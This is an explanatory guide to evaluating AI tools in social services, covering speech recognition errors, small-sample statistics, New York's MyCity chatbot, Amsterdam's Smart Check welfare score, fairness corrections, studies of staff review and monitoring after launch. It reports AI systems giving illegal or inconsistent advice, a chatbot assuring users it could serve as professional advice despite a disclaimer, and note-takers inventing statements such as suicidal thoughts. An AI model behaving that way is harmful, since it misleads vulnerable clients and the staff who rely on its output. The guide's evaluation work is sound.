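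Transcripts of people with speech impairments can contain so many errors that they are useless. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reviews research on dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used in speaking. Word error rates in that research often exceed 30% for moderate impairment and 60% for severe. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) also lists worse results for people with Parkinson's disease and Down syndrome. The gap looks smaller for people with memory problems and dementia. In one study the paper cites, word error rates across several tasks ranged from 23% to 34% for people with cognitive problems and from 15% to 34% for other older adults.

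Staff can't reliably guess whose speech the tool will transcribe poorly. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), a study of 13 speakers, the software made a fairly average number of errors for the man who hesitated and repeated himself most, but the highest number for the man with the second most hesitations. An office that serves stroke survivors should try the tool with several of them, with their consent.

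The word error rate can hide changes of meaning and the extra burden on speakers the software handles badly, as Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) show in *Beyond Word Error Rate*. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) explains that, for people who stutter, the error count depends on whether the correct transcript keeps the repeated sounds or gives only the intended words. An office will usually want the intended words in a care assessment, but it may need a verbatim record when someone discloses abuse. For most purposes, the workers can mark each place where the meaning has changed instead of counting word errors.

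### How much a small test can show

If workers check 100 notes and find no grave errors, the tool may still make them. A tool that makes grave errors in 3% of notes has about a 5% chance of producing 100 notes without one (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, the result therefore rules out only error rates above about 3%. When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of notes gives this limit approximately.

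| Cases checked with no error | True error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the workers find errors in 12 of 100 notes, the true rate is probably between 7% and 20%. That is enough to reject a vendor's claim of 98% accuracy, if the vendor counted errors in the same way, but not to decide whether the tool meets a 10% limit on errors. If they find errors in 48 of 400 notes, the range narrows to between 9% and 16%, so checking four times as many notes makes the range roughly half as wide.

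Comparing groups takes far more cases. If the tool makes errors in 4 of 50 notes about English speakers and in 8 of 50 about clients with an interpreter, the second error rate is twice the first. But if 12 errors fell at random among 100 notes split into two groups of 50, one group would have at least eight of them about 36% of the time. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the tool treats the groups differently. To have a good chance of detecting a real gap between 8% and 16%, the workers would need to check about 260 notes from each group, which few charities could do.

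These ranges hold only if the workers drew the cases at random from the kind of work the tool will do, so they don't apply to the 20 hard cases.

### Changing one detail in a paired case

A small organization can check whether the tool treats groups of clients differently by giving it two versions of the same case that differ in one detail. Workers might take 40 case notes, change "she" to "he" throughout, and ask the tool to summarize both versions. A colleague who doesn't know which version is which then counts the care needs in each summary. Because the notes are otherwise identical, differences in the clients' circumstances can't explain a difference in the summaries.

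Two versions of a note may get different summaries by chance, because a language model may summarize even the same note differently each time. The workers should first run some unchanged notes twice to see how much the output varies, then look only at the pairs whose summaries differ. If ten pairs differ and the woman's version lists fewer needs in nine of them, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. A split of seven to three or wider would arise by chance about 34% of the time, so it isn't good evidence that the tool treats women differently.

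To test a note-taker, two people with different accents can act out the same visit. To test a risk score, workers can change the postcode or the client's age, if the vendor lets them enter invented cases. They should drop any pair in which the change creates an absurd case, such as a pregnant man.

A paired test shows only whether the tool reacts to the detail that was changed. Suppose a risk score counts past contacts with public services, and poorer families have more of these contacts because they depend on those services. Swapping the names in a case would not change the score, but the score would still rank poorer families as higher risk.

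### What repeated questions revealed about MyCity

The simplest way to test a chatbot is to ask it the same question again. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to explain city rules to business owners. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organization, tested it with questions whose answers anyone could look up. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot told reporters businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city.

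The city's chatbot also told The Markup's reporters that landlords did not have to accept tenants on rental assistance. When another news site, Quartz, asked the same question, the chatbot answered that they did, which is generally the law. A tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord made no repairs, and the chatbot firmly answered no. The reporters entered the lawyer's exact words twice and received very different answers. By then the city had added a warning against using the responses as professional advice, but when the reporters asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice, it answered yes.

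People who knew the subject quickly found the worst errors. Rosalind Black, housing director at the nonprofit Legal Services NYC, tested the chatbot herself after hearing of the reporters' results. It told her that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked, according to HackerNoon's *Businesses are being told to break the law*, a republished copy of the original investigation.

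The city promised improvements, but nearly two years later its auditors found the same kind of fault. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the chatbot gave no information about business trash disposal when first asked, then answered in detail on a second try. It gave no useful reply about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when asked about a "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. The city's own staff had also reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. It had failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was.

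The technology office replied that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded. Dividing by the number of questions asked gave an accuracy rate between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The two sides also disagreed about users' ratings. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 disliked it. The office divided negative ratings by all responses and got about 2%, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure of 71% could overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed users may be more likely to click.

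Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

A charity can copy the reporters' method in an afternoon. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in four, asking once will reveal the fault 25% of the time, and asking five times will reveal it 76% of the time. Workers should start a new conversation for each attempt and vary the wording, with some spelling mistakes and some questions in clients' other languages. A question should count as failed if any of the five answers is wrong, because a client normally asks only once. When estimating an error rate, workers should count 20 questions asked five times each as 20 cases, not 100, since answers to the same question tend to be alike.

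### Shadow running and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Shadow running means running a tool on real cases without letting its output affect them. Unlike a test on past cases, it can show how the tool handles this month's half-finished forms and how much work it creates. Staff decide cases as usual, while someone else stores the tool's output where staff can't see it. After a few weeks, the two caseworkers compare the output with the staff's decisions and settle the differences. They should also examine some cases that neither the tool nor the staff flagged, because otherwise they won't find the ones that both missed.

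Amsterdam followed a similar path with Smart Check, a risk score meant to select welfare applications for investigation. City staff built it themselves, so they knew far more about it than a buyer of vendor AI would. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes unusually thorough safeguards. The model used 15 characteristics, which excluded gender, nationality, age and stand-ins such as postcodes. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It also consulted data protection bodies and the firm Deloitte, which all approved. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the tool in the Dutch Algorithm Register, adds that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff were also trained not to trust the score too much.

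The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, still objected. It persuaded the city to drop some variables. In March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Before the pilot, Amsterdam ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organizations do, and found that they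 more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

Whether a tool looks biased, and against whom, can depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated these figures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
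| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third suggests bias against Dutch ones. All three are correct, but they conflict because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data needed investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Those rates depend on the judgment of past investigators, which may have been biased. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Like the city, a buyer should choose its measure before the test, or it may pick whichever one makes the tool look best.

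City staff changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from different nationalities. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so in mid-2023 the city piloted it on nearly 1,600 live applications.

The results were much worse. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was barely any better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have changed, but the new bias was harder to explain.

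Some of the gap may have been due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. With more wrong flags, chance would be a less likely explanation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center, however, a person reviewed the same applications.

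Project manager Paul de Koning said the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

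People involved still disagree about what the failure means. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the idea was wrong from the start, because past behavior is no basis for judging what a citizen will do. He also warned that balancing one characteristic at a time could leave groups such as migrant women worse off. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why people hold an algorithm to a higher standard than staff. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, wonders what the city could have achieved by spending the money on hiring people to contact residents instead.

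Berkers is right that stopping did not make the welfare office fair. But the model had failed to produce fewer and better investigations, its main purpose, and that was reason enough to stop even without the bias. One failed model can't settle whether such a score could ever be fair, but it shows that a good result on past cases guarantees little. Before the pilot, the city had stated in its register that the model selected applications better than staff and treated almost all groups more equally.

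A limited pilot should compare the tool with the old method. A charity could run the pilot with one team for six weeks, assigning each incoming case at random to one or the other. Staff should check every output from the tool, and the manager should write down in advance which result would end the pilot. Labeling a tool "beta" doesn't limit who can use it. New York kept its chatbot in beta for more than two years while it was open to anyone.

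### When the buyer can change only the output

A buyer that finds a disparity should first ask the vendor to fix the model. If the vendor won't, the buyer can adjust the results, for instance by moving the threshold or relabeling borderline cases. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections in a simulation set in a college rather than a social service. The tool predicts at enrollment which students won't complete their program, so that advisers can offer them help.

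The researchers had 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They couldn't experiment on the college's live system, so they built a replica and made their corrections without looking inside it or retraining it. They tested the corrections on 42,138 records they had set aside. The table shows the effect of trying to even out results for domestic and international students. In the table, a missed case is an unflagged student who did not complete the program, and a false alarm is a flagged student who did.

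| Correction | Missed cases, domestic | Missed cases, international | False alarms, domestic | False alarms, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% |
| One new threshold for everyone (GetFair) | 50% | 56% | 5% | 2% |
| Separate adjustment for each group (Decoupled Classifiers) | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% |
| Relabel borderline cases (Reject Option) | 38% | 58% | 12% | 2% |
| Flip results with a high bias score (MBS) | 44% | 55% | 8% | 2% |
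| Correct results for the smaller group (Bias Mitigation) | 44% | 77% | 8% | 1% |
| Flag about half of each group (GBCP) | 16% | 9% | 37% | 50% |

The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them. Bias Mitigation did the most damage. It treated the smaller group as disadvantaged and relabeled 706 international students as likely to succeed, although the tool already missed most of those who needed help. Reject Option also treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. When the researchers set it to treat domestic students as the disadvantaged group instead, the gap between the two groups' flag rates fell from 16 percentage points to under 9, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44% to 50%.

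GBCP caught most of the struggling students, but only by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term.

A correction can also make a disparity look solved. When the researchers used MBS to even out results for men and women, it almost eliminated the gap in false alarms by flagging far fewer students. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the figure on the dashboard improves while more students go without help.

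The exact percentages won't apply to another tool, and the researchers can't say how closely their replica matches the live system. The outcome measure is also crude because it counts a student who transfers to another college as a failure. Two of the bad results came from treating a small group as a disadvantaged one, a mistake that a buyer who knows its clients could avoid. Even then, no adjustment can satisfy every measure of fairness when base rates differ between groups.

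After any correction, the buyer should recount missed cases and false alarms for each group and check that staff can handle the new number of flags. It also needs legal advice before setting different thresholds by sex, race or nationality, because discrimination law may forbid them.

It is often safer to change the procedures around the score than the score itself. Staff can review a random sample of unflagged cases from the group the tool tends to miss, and clients can ask for help without being flagged. If an AI note-taker garbles the speech of a man recovering from a stroke, his social worker can switch it off and write the notes by hand. Very small groups need this individual attention anyway. The Ontario test set had only 42 students whose gender was recorded as neither male nor female, far too few to tell whether any correction had helped them.

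## Making staff review catch the tool's errors

Some errors will reach live cases however carefully a buyer tests a tool. Vendors and public policies usually rely on a staff member, known in the industry as the "human in the loop", to catch them, as Newcastle does with its AI note-taker. This protects clients only if staff notice the errors and feel free to correct them. Researchers have studied several groups of workers doing this job, and some groups did it much better than others.

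### Caseworkers with a chatbot in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, a randomized experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit outreach organizations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and often a dozen other programs, so they can't be experts in all of them.

The researchers first built a bank of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. They took the topics from federal data on the errors states make and had GPT-4 draft the questions. Experts who had worked as SNAP auditors in two states revised the questions, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status.

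Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 questions from the bank. The researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. They had chosen the suggestions in advance from real language model answers, so they controlled how many were wrong.

| Quality of the suggestions | Suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
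|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 31 | 49% |
| Low | 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium | 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| High | 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The questions were hard on purpose. Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%, and the caseworkers thought only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

Even the low-quality suggestions helped caseworkers on average, but individual wrong suggestions made their results much worse. The researchers compared results on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

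| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Most caseworkers could answer the easy questions on their own, but fewer than a third got them right after seeing a wrong suggestion. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four easy questions and the researchers picked the most plausible wrong answers they could find.

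The table also gives a rough idea of how good a chatbot must be before it helps. If a right suggestion raises accuracy by *G* points and a wrong one lowers it by *L*, the chatbot helps only if its share of right suggestions is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

On the hard questions, a right suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one subtracted 9, so a chatbot would help on balance if it was right more than 17% of the time. On the easy questions, a right suggestion added 10 points and a wrong one subtracted 45, so the chatbot would have to be right more than 81% of the time. An office may gain most by using the chatbot only for questions its staff can't answer. Gosciak and colleagues add that staff should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible.

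Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Once the chatbots were more than about 80% accurate, caseworkers' accuracy no longer kept up with the chatbots' accuracy. Those who saw only correct suggestions answered just 65% of the hard questions correctly, although they could have scored 100% by copying the suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

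The caseworkers had little basis for trusting or distrusting the chatbot. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Telling staff to trust the chatbot more would make them more accurate when it was right and even less accurate when it was wrong. To do better, they need a way to check the suggestions, which this experiment didn't allow.

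The suggestions saved almost no time either. The median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, even though the caseworkers didn't have to type the question into a chatbot.

### How 21 points became 40%

Across all the chatbots, suggestions raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 70.4%, a gain of 21.4 percentage points, or about 44% in relative terms. Nava, which built a chatbot for these caseworkers, describes the gain as "an average of 40%" in a report by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. Both ways of reporting the gain are legitimate, but "40%" sounds almost twice as large. On the 45-question test, the gain means 32 right answers instead of 22. A vendor whose tool raised accuracy from 5% to 7% could also advertise a 40% improvement, so a buyer should ask for the accuracy before and after.

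The average also depends on which chatbots the researchers chose to show. More than half of the 94 caseworkers saw one that was at least 96% accurate. Nava's own chatbot got between 76% and 82% of the questions right on the tests the caseworkers took. That is roughly between the accuracy levels shown to the low-quality group, which gained 8 points, and the medium-quality group, which gained 24. On 89 questions, the Nava chatbot's accuracy was 85% with multiple-choice options and 76% when it had to answer in its own words.

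Nava tried its chatbot in real work during a 14-week pilot that included 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot drew its answers from approved sources and linked to them so caseworkers could check its answers. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it. They submitted an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. When asked whether they would recommend it, 40% were clearly positive and about 29% were negative.

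Evidence that the chatbot made the work less burdensome was inconclusive, partly because few people answered the final survey. The 40% figure comes from the experiment with prepared suggestions, not from the pilot. Nava employees helped write both studies, so neither is an independent evaluation of Nava's product.

### Uneven checking of AI notes

A social worker who checks an AI-drafted note has an advantage over the Los Angeles caseworkers, because she was at the meeting it describes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews in English and Scottish councils suggest that social workers may still not check the notes carefully. The institute conducted the 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organization concerned with people's legal rights in social care. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools.

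Many interviewees were enthusiastic. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who no longer worked at weekends and mentions another who could see four times as many people a month. Some neurodivergent and disabled staff found the tools made the job much more accessible. Other interviewees saved only two or three minutes here and there.

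The drafts also contained things nobody had said. One tool recorded that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed and removed the statement. But an interviewee said that wrong names, or someone talking about their cat, had ended up in children's files because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. Another social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

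Social workers varied widely in how carefully they checked AI drafts. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar transcript, researcher Oliver Bruff describes some who went through each draft line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the draft into the council's system. None of the interviewees thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. This suggests that some social workers probably overestimate how well they check.

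A careful reader can still miss a pattern that no single draft reveals. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. The paired cases described earlier are a better way to find such patterns than asking each worker to read more closely.

Social workers nevertheless answer for the result. In *Scribe and Prejudice*, Rowley quotes a passage of the institute's report stating that they "assume full responsibility" for the tools, although they disagree about how reliable the tools are. The institute warned that they could face professional or legal consequences for errors that began in the software. Guidance also varies between councils. Some ban the tools from statutory assessments and safeguarding work, while others allow or encourage them there.

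Interviews like these can show what goes wrong, but they don't show how often, and neither do the councils' own evaluations of time saved.

### What carers consider fair

Whether anyone checks the notes also matters to the people they describe and their carers. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, and analyzes the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each carer read about a social worker visiting Alex, who has mobility problems, to assess what care is needed. The researchers randomly varied only how the social worker took notes. The carers then rated nine aspects of fairness on a five-point scale.

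| Aspect of fairness | Social worker typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Enough control for Alex | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

Ratings for typed notes and checked AI summaries did not differ significantly on six of the nine aspects, including the first three in the table. The checked summary did worse than the typed notes on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only necessary information. The unchecked summary did worse than both on eight of the nine aspects.

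The researchers also sorted the carers' written comments into four broad attitudes: enthusiasm, cautious adoption, pragmatic acceptance that the technology was inevitable, and rejection of its use in social care. Even the enthusiasts didn't want to remove the human check. Many cautious adopters wanted the client to give clear consent, then see the summary and be able to correct it. Letting the client read the draft would also add a second reviewer who was present for the whole conversation.

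These carers came from an online panel and were judging a made-up case. They were told that the social worker had compared the summary with the conversation and corrected it where necessary. Carers at a real council would have to trust that this had happened. A council whose staff skim each draft for two minutes could still tell clients that a social worker reviews every summary, and would probably get much the same approval.

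### Hotline staff who saw wrong scores

Child protection offers stronger evidence that staff can make up for a tool's mistakes. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child abuse hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide not to investigate the family.

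The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong values, often zeros, into some of the calculations. Using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the displayed scores and the staff's decisions.

Staff clearly paid attention to the score. The share of referrals they investigated stayed at about 45% overall but rose from 58% to 71% among those that should have carried the mandatory label. They also used their own judgment. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services in more than half of the underrated cases they visited and in only 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline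 staff had good reasons for ignoring the low scores.

Staff did less well when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They were somewhat more likely to reject a wrong label, but they still investigated most wrongly labeled families.

These results don't prove that anyone noticed a wrong score. Staff had heard the caller's account and could open the records the score was supposed to summarize, so they may have judged the family on that evidence. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had learned to make decisions before the score existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

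### Two trials of risk scores

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether giving staff a risk score makes children safer. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children.

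At each meeting, a team member read the caller's full account aloud. Someone, usually the supervisor, could then look up the score, which predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Teams didn't have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one. They then talked until they all agreed on what to do.

The researchers followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit also improved slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. A January 2025 version of the paper by Grimon and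 Mills put the fall in injury admissions at 29%. The score probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

The teams achieved this without doing what the score suggested. They investigated more of the children who later turned out to be in danger and fewer who were doing well, but no more of the children with high scores than before. Their meeting notes also included more about family structure and changes at home. Grimon and Mills think that with the score, the teams didn't have to dig through a family's history, which left more time to discuss the new report. They also estimate that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse, but they could not legally test that.

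A newer trial found a different pattern. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer children were reported again. New reports are a weaker measure of safety than hospital visits because they depend on someone noticing a problem and calling. Neither trial found evidence that the score widened racial disparities, although only about 4% of the children in the Colorado trial were Black.

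### Why some reviewers did better

| Setting | What staff could compare the output with | How they reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles experiment | Their own knowledge of the rules | Alone, in under 40 seconds a question |
| AI note-takers in councils | Their memory of the visit, and the transcript if they opened it | Usually alone, for anything from two minutes to an hour or more |
| Allegheny hotline | The call and the county's records | Alone, with a supervisor's approval for some overrides |
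| Colorado teams | The call and the county's records | In a group that had to agree |

The most likely reason the results differ is that the child protection staff had their own evidence about each case. A hotline worker who has just heard a caller describe a bruised child can judge the case without knowing that the tool's score of 6 is wrong, but a caseworker with a half-remembered rule and a confident suggestion from the tool has little else to judge by.

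The tools also differ in how much they leave staff to decide. The caseworker could simply accept the chatbot's complete answer, while the team with a score of 14 still had to decide what to do. An AI draft is closer to the chatbot's answer because it is ready to paste into the file.

Some of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. The Los Angeles caseworkers had to match experts' answers, while the Allegheny researchers mainly compared decisions with a corrected score that could be wrong about a family. No study changed these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each matters.

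### Does a human check make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring a human check can make matters worse. In Green's view, people can't reliably provide the protection these policies expect, but the policies still give officials and the public "a false sense of security", so agencies adopt flawed tools for important decisions and escape responsibility for the harm. One of Green's examples is the right to override a tool's suggestions, which looks like quality control but leaves the tool's faults in place.

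Much of the newer evidence supports this. The Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The carers rated an AI summary much more highly once they read that a social worker had checked it, and a real council could get those higher ratings without checking well. In the councils the Ada Lovelace Institute studied, social workers had become responsible for the tool's errors.

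The child protection studies are the best reply to doubts about staff review. In Allegheny, staff who were free to disagree with the tool protected some children whose scores were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that any system can develop such faults, so removing human judgment would be riskier. The Colorado trial is stronger evidence, because children did better when staff combined the score with their own judgment. Parker's reply is that a checked AI draft may be as good as the notes an overworked social worker would have written without it.

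These replies don't fully answer Green. The Colorado score was a reasonably good predictor, and the researchers also checked it against hospital records, so the trial can't show whether staff would have made up for a poor one. In Allegheny, more than half of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label were still investigated.

Green accepts that human oversight might be a fair compromise if it worked. An office can find out whether its own review works, and until it has, it shouldn't count that review as a reason to accept a tool with known faults.

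### A review procedure for a small team

The studies suggest five steps that could help staff catch more errors. None tested any of these steps on its own, so the table shows how much support each one has.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Set aside time for checking | Interviews only. Social workers described rushed checks and errors in files, but nobody measured how many errors a longer check catches |
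| Put the source beside the output | Indirect. Allegheny staff had the records and made up for some wrong scores |
| Record a judgment before seeing the output | Weak. The Colorado teams heard the report before the score, but the trial didn't test the order |
| Plant errors to see who catches them | Used for measurement in the Los Angeles experiment. Untested as a way to improve checking |
| Don't penalize overrides | Indirect. Staff in Allegheny and Colorado were free to disagree, but nobody compared them with staff who weren't |

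The manager should decide how long a proper check takes and reduce the caseload to allow for it. One manager in the Ada Lovelace study hoped that the AI note-taker would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. That would double the drafts to check and use up the time for checking them. Stephen Morgan, service director at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said in the CELCIS webinar that the council had decided not to use the saved time to give social workers more cases. The council requires staff to edit every note and asks their managers to review the quality of the records.

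A worker checking a draft needs the transcript or recording open next to it. She needs the policy passage to check a chatbot's answer, and the pay stub or letter behind the figure to check an eligibility system. She should start with any statement about danger and anything that could change the decision. Gosciak and colleagues recommend that chatbots quote the policy word for word, but warn that this helps only if staff have the time and motivation to read it. They also cite research in which citations increased people's trust in an answer. Staff might therefore see a link and assume the answer is right without opening it.

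Before opening an AI draft, the worker can write down the five most important facts from the visit. This takes a couple of minutes and makes it easier to notice if the draft leaves one out. Before looking at a risk score, she can record what she would do and why, and afterward record whether she changed her mind. With a chatbot, it makes sense to write her own answer first when she thinks she knows it, because wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions.

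To plant errors, a colleague changes copies of old drafts, for instance by deleting a fall or adding a referral that never happened, and gives them to staff to check. Staff should know that the office does this, and the altered copies must never get into real files. If the tool makes grave errors in a share *e* of its drafts and staff catch a share *c* of them, the share of drafts that reach the file with a grave error is

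*e*(1 − *c*).

Suppose the office's earlier test found grave errors in 5% of drafts, and staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. Then 1.5% of drafts, or six out of every 400, would go into the file with a grave error. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. It may also be lower in everyday work, since people tend to check more carefully when they know it's a test. If the office can't accept six grave errors in 400 drafts, it needs to improve the check, change tools, or write those notes by hand.

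Finally, overriding the tool shouldn't be harder than accepting its output. If staff have to give a written reason only when they disagree, a tired worker will be tempted to agree. The office can ask for a one-line reason in both cases. If an override turns out to be wrong, the manager should treat it no more harshly than a wrong output that someone accepted. Managers also shouldn't set a target for reducing overrides, because fewer overrides can mean that staff have stopped checking.

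## Monitoring the tool after it goes live

A tool that passed its tests in the spring can make twice as many mistakes by autumn. The vendor may have updated it, a benefit rule may have changed, or the office may have taken on clients whose speech or paperwork the tool handles badly. Staff who check outputs one case at a time can easily miss the increase, so someone also has to count errors across cases.

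### What to watch, and who watches it

| What to watch each month | Who does it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of outputs | A caseworker who didn't handle those cases | The tool has got worse, or staff are checking it less carefully |
| Overrides | The team manager | A rise suggests more errors. A fall may mean staff have stopped checking |
| Complaints, and appeals won and lost | Whoever answers them | Clients are running into the same fault |
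| Outcomes by group, such as denials by disability or language | Whoever prepares the statistics | A rule or model is treating one group wrongly |
| The vendor's version changes | Whoever manages the contract | Earlier test results no longer apply |
| Cases the tool never flagged | A caseworker | The tool is missing people it should find |

The sample should follow a fixed rule, such as every eighth note, so that nobody can leave out the notes with bad errors. For an AI note-taker, the reviewer compares each sampled note with the recording and counts the errors in the tool's draft and, separately, the errors that remained after the caseworker's check. If only the second count rises, the tool probably hasn't changed, and the manager should look at how staff are checking. For an eligibility system, the reviewer works out each result by hand, and samples denials separately from approvals because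 a wrong denial usually does more harm.

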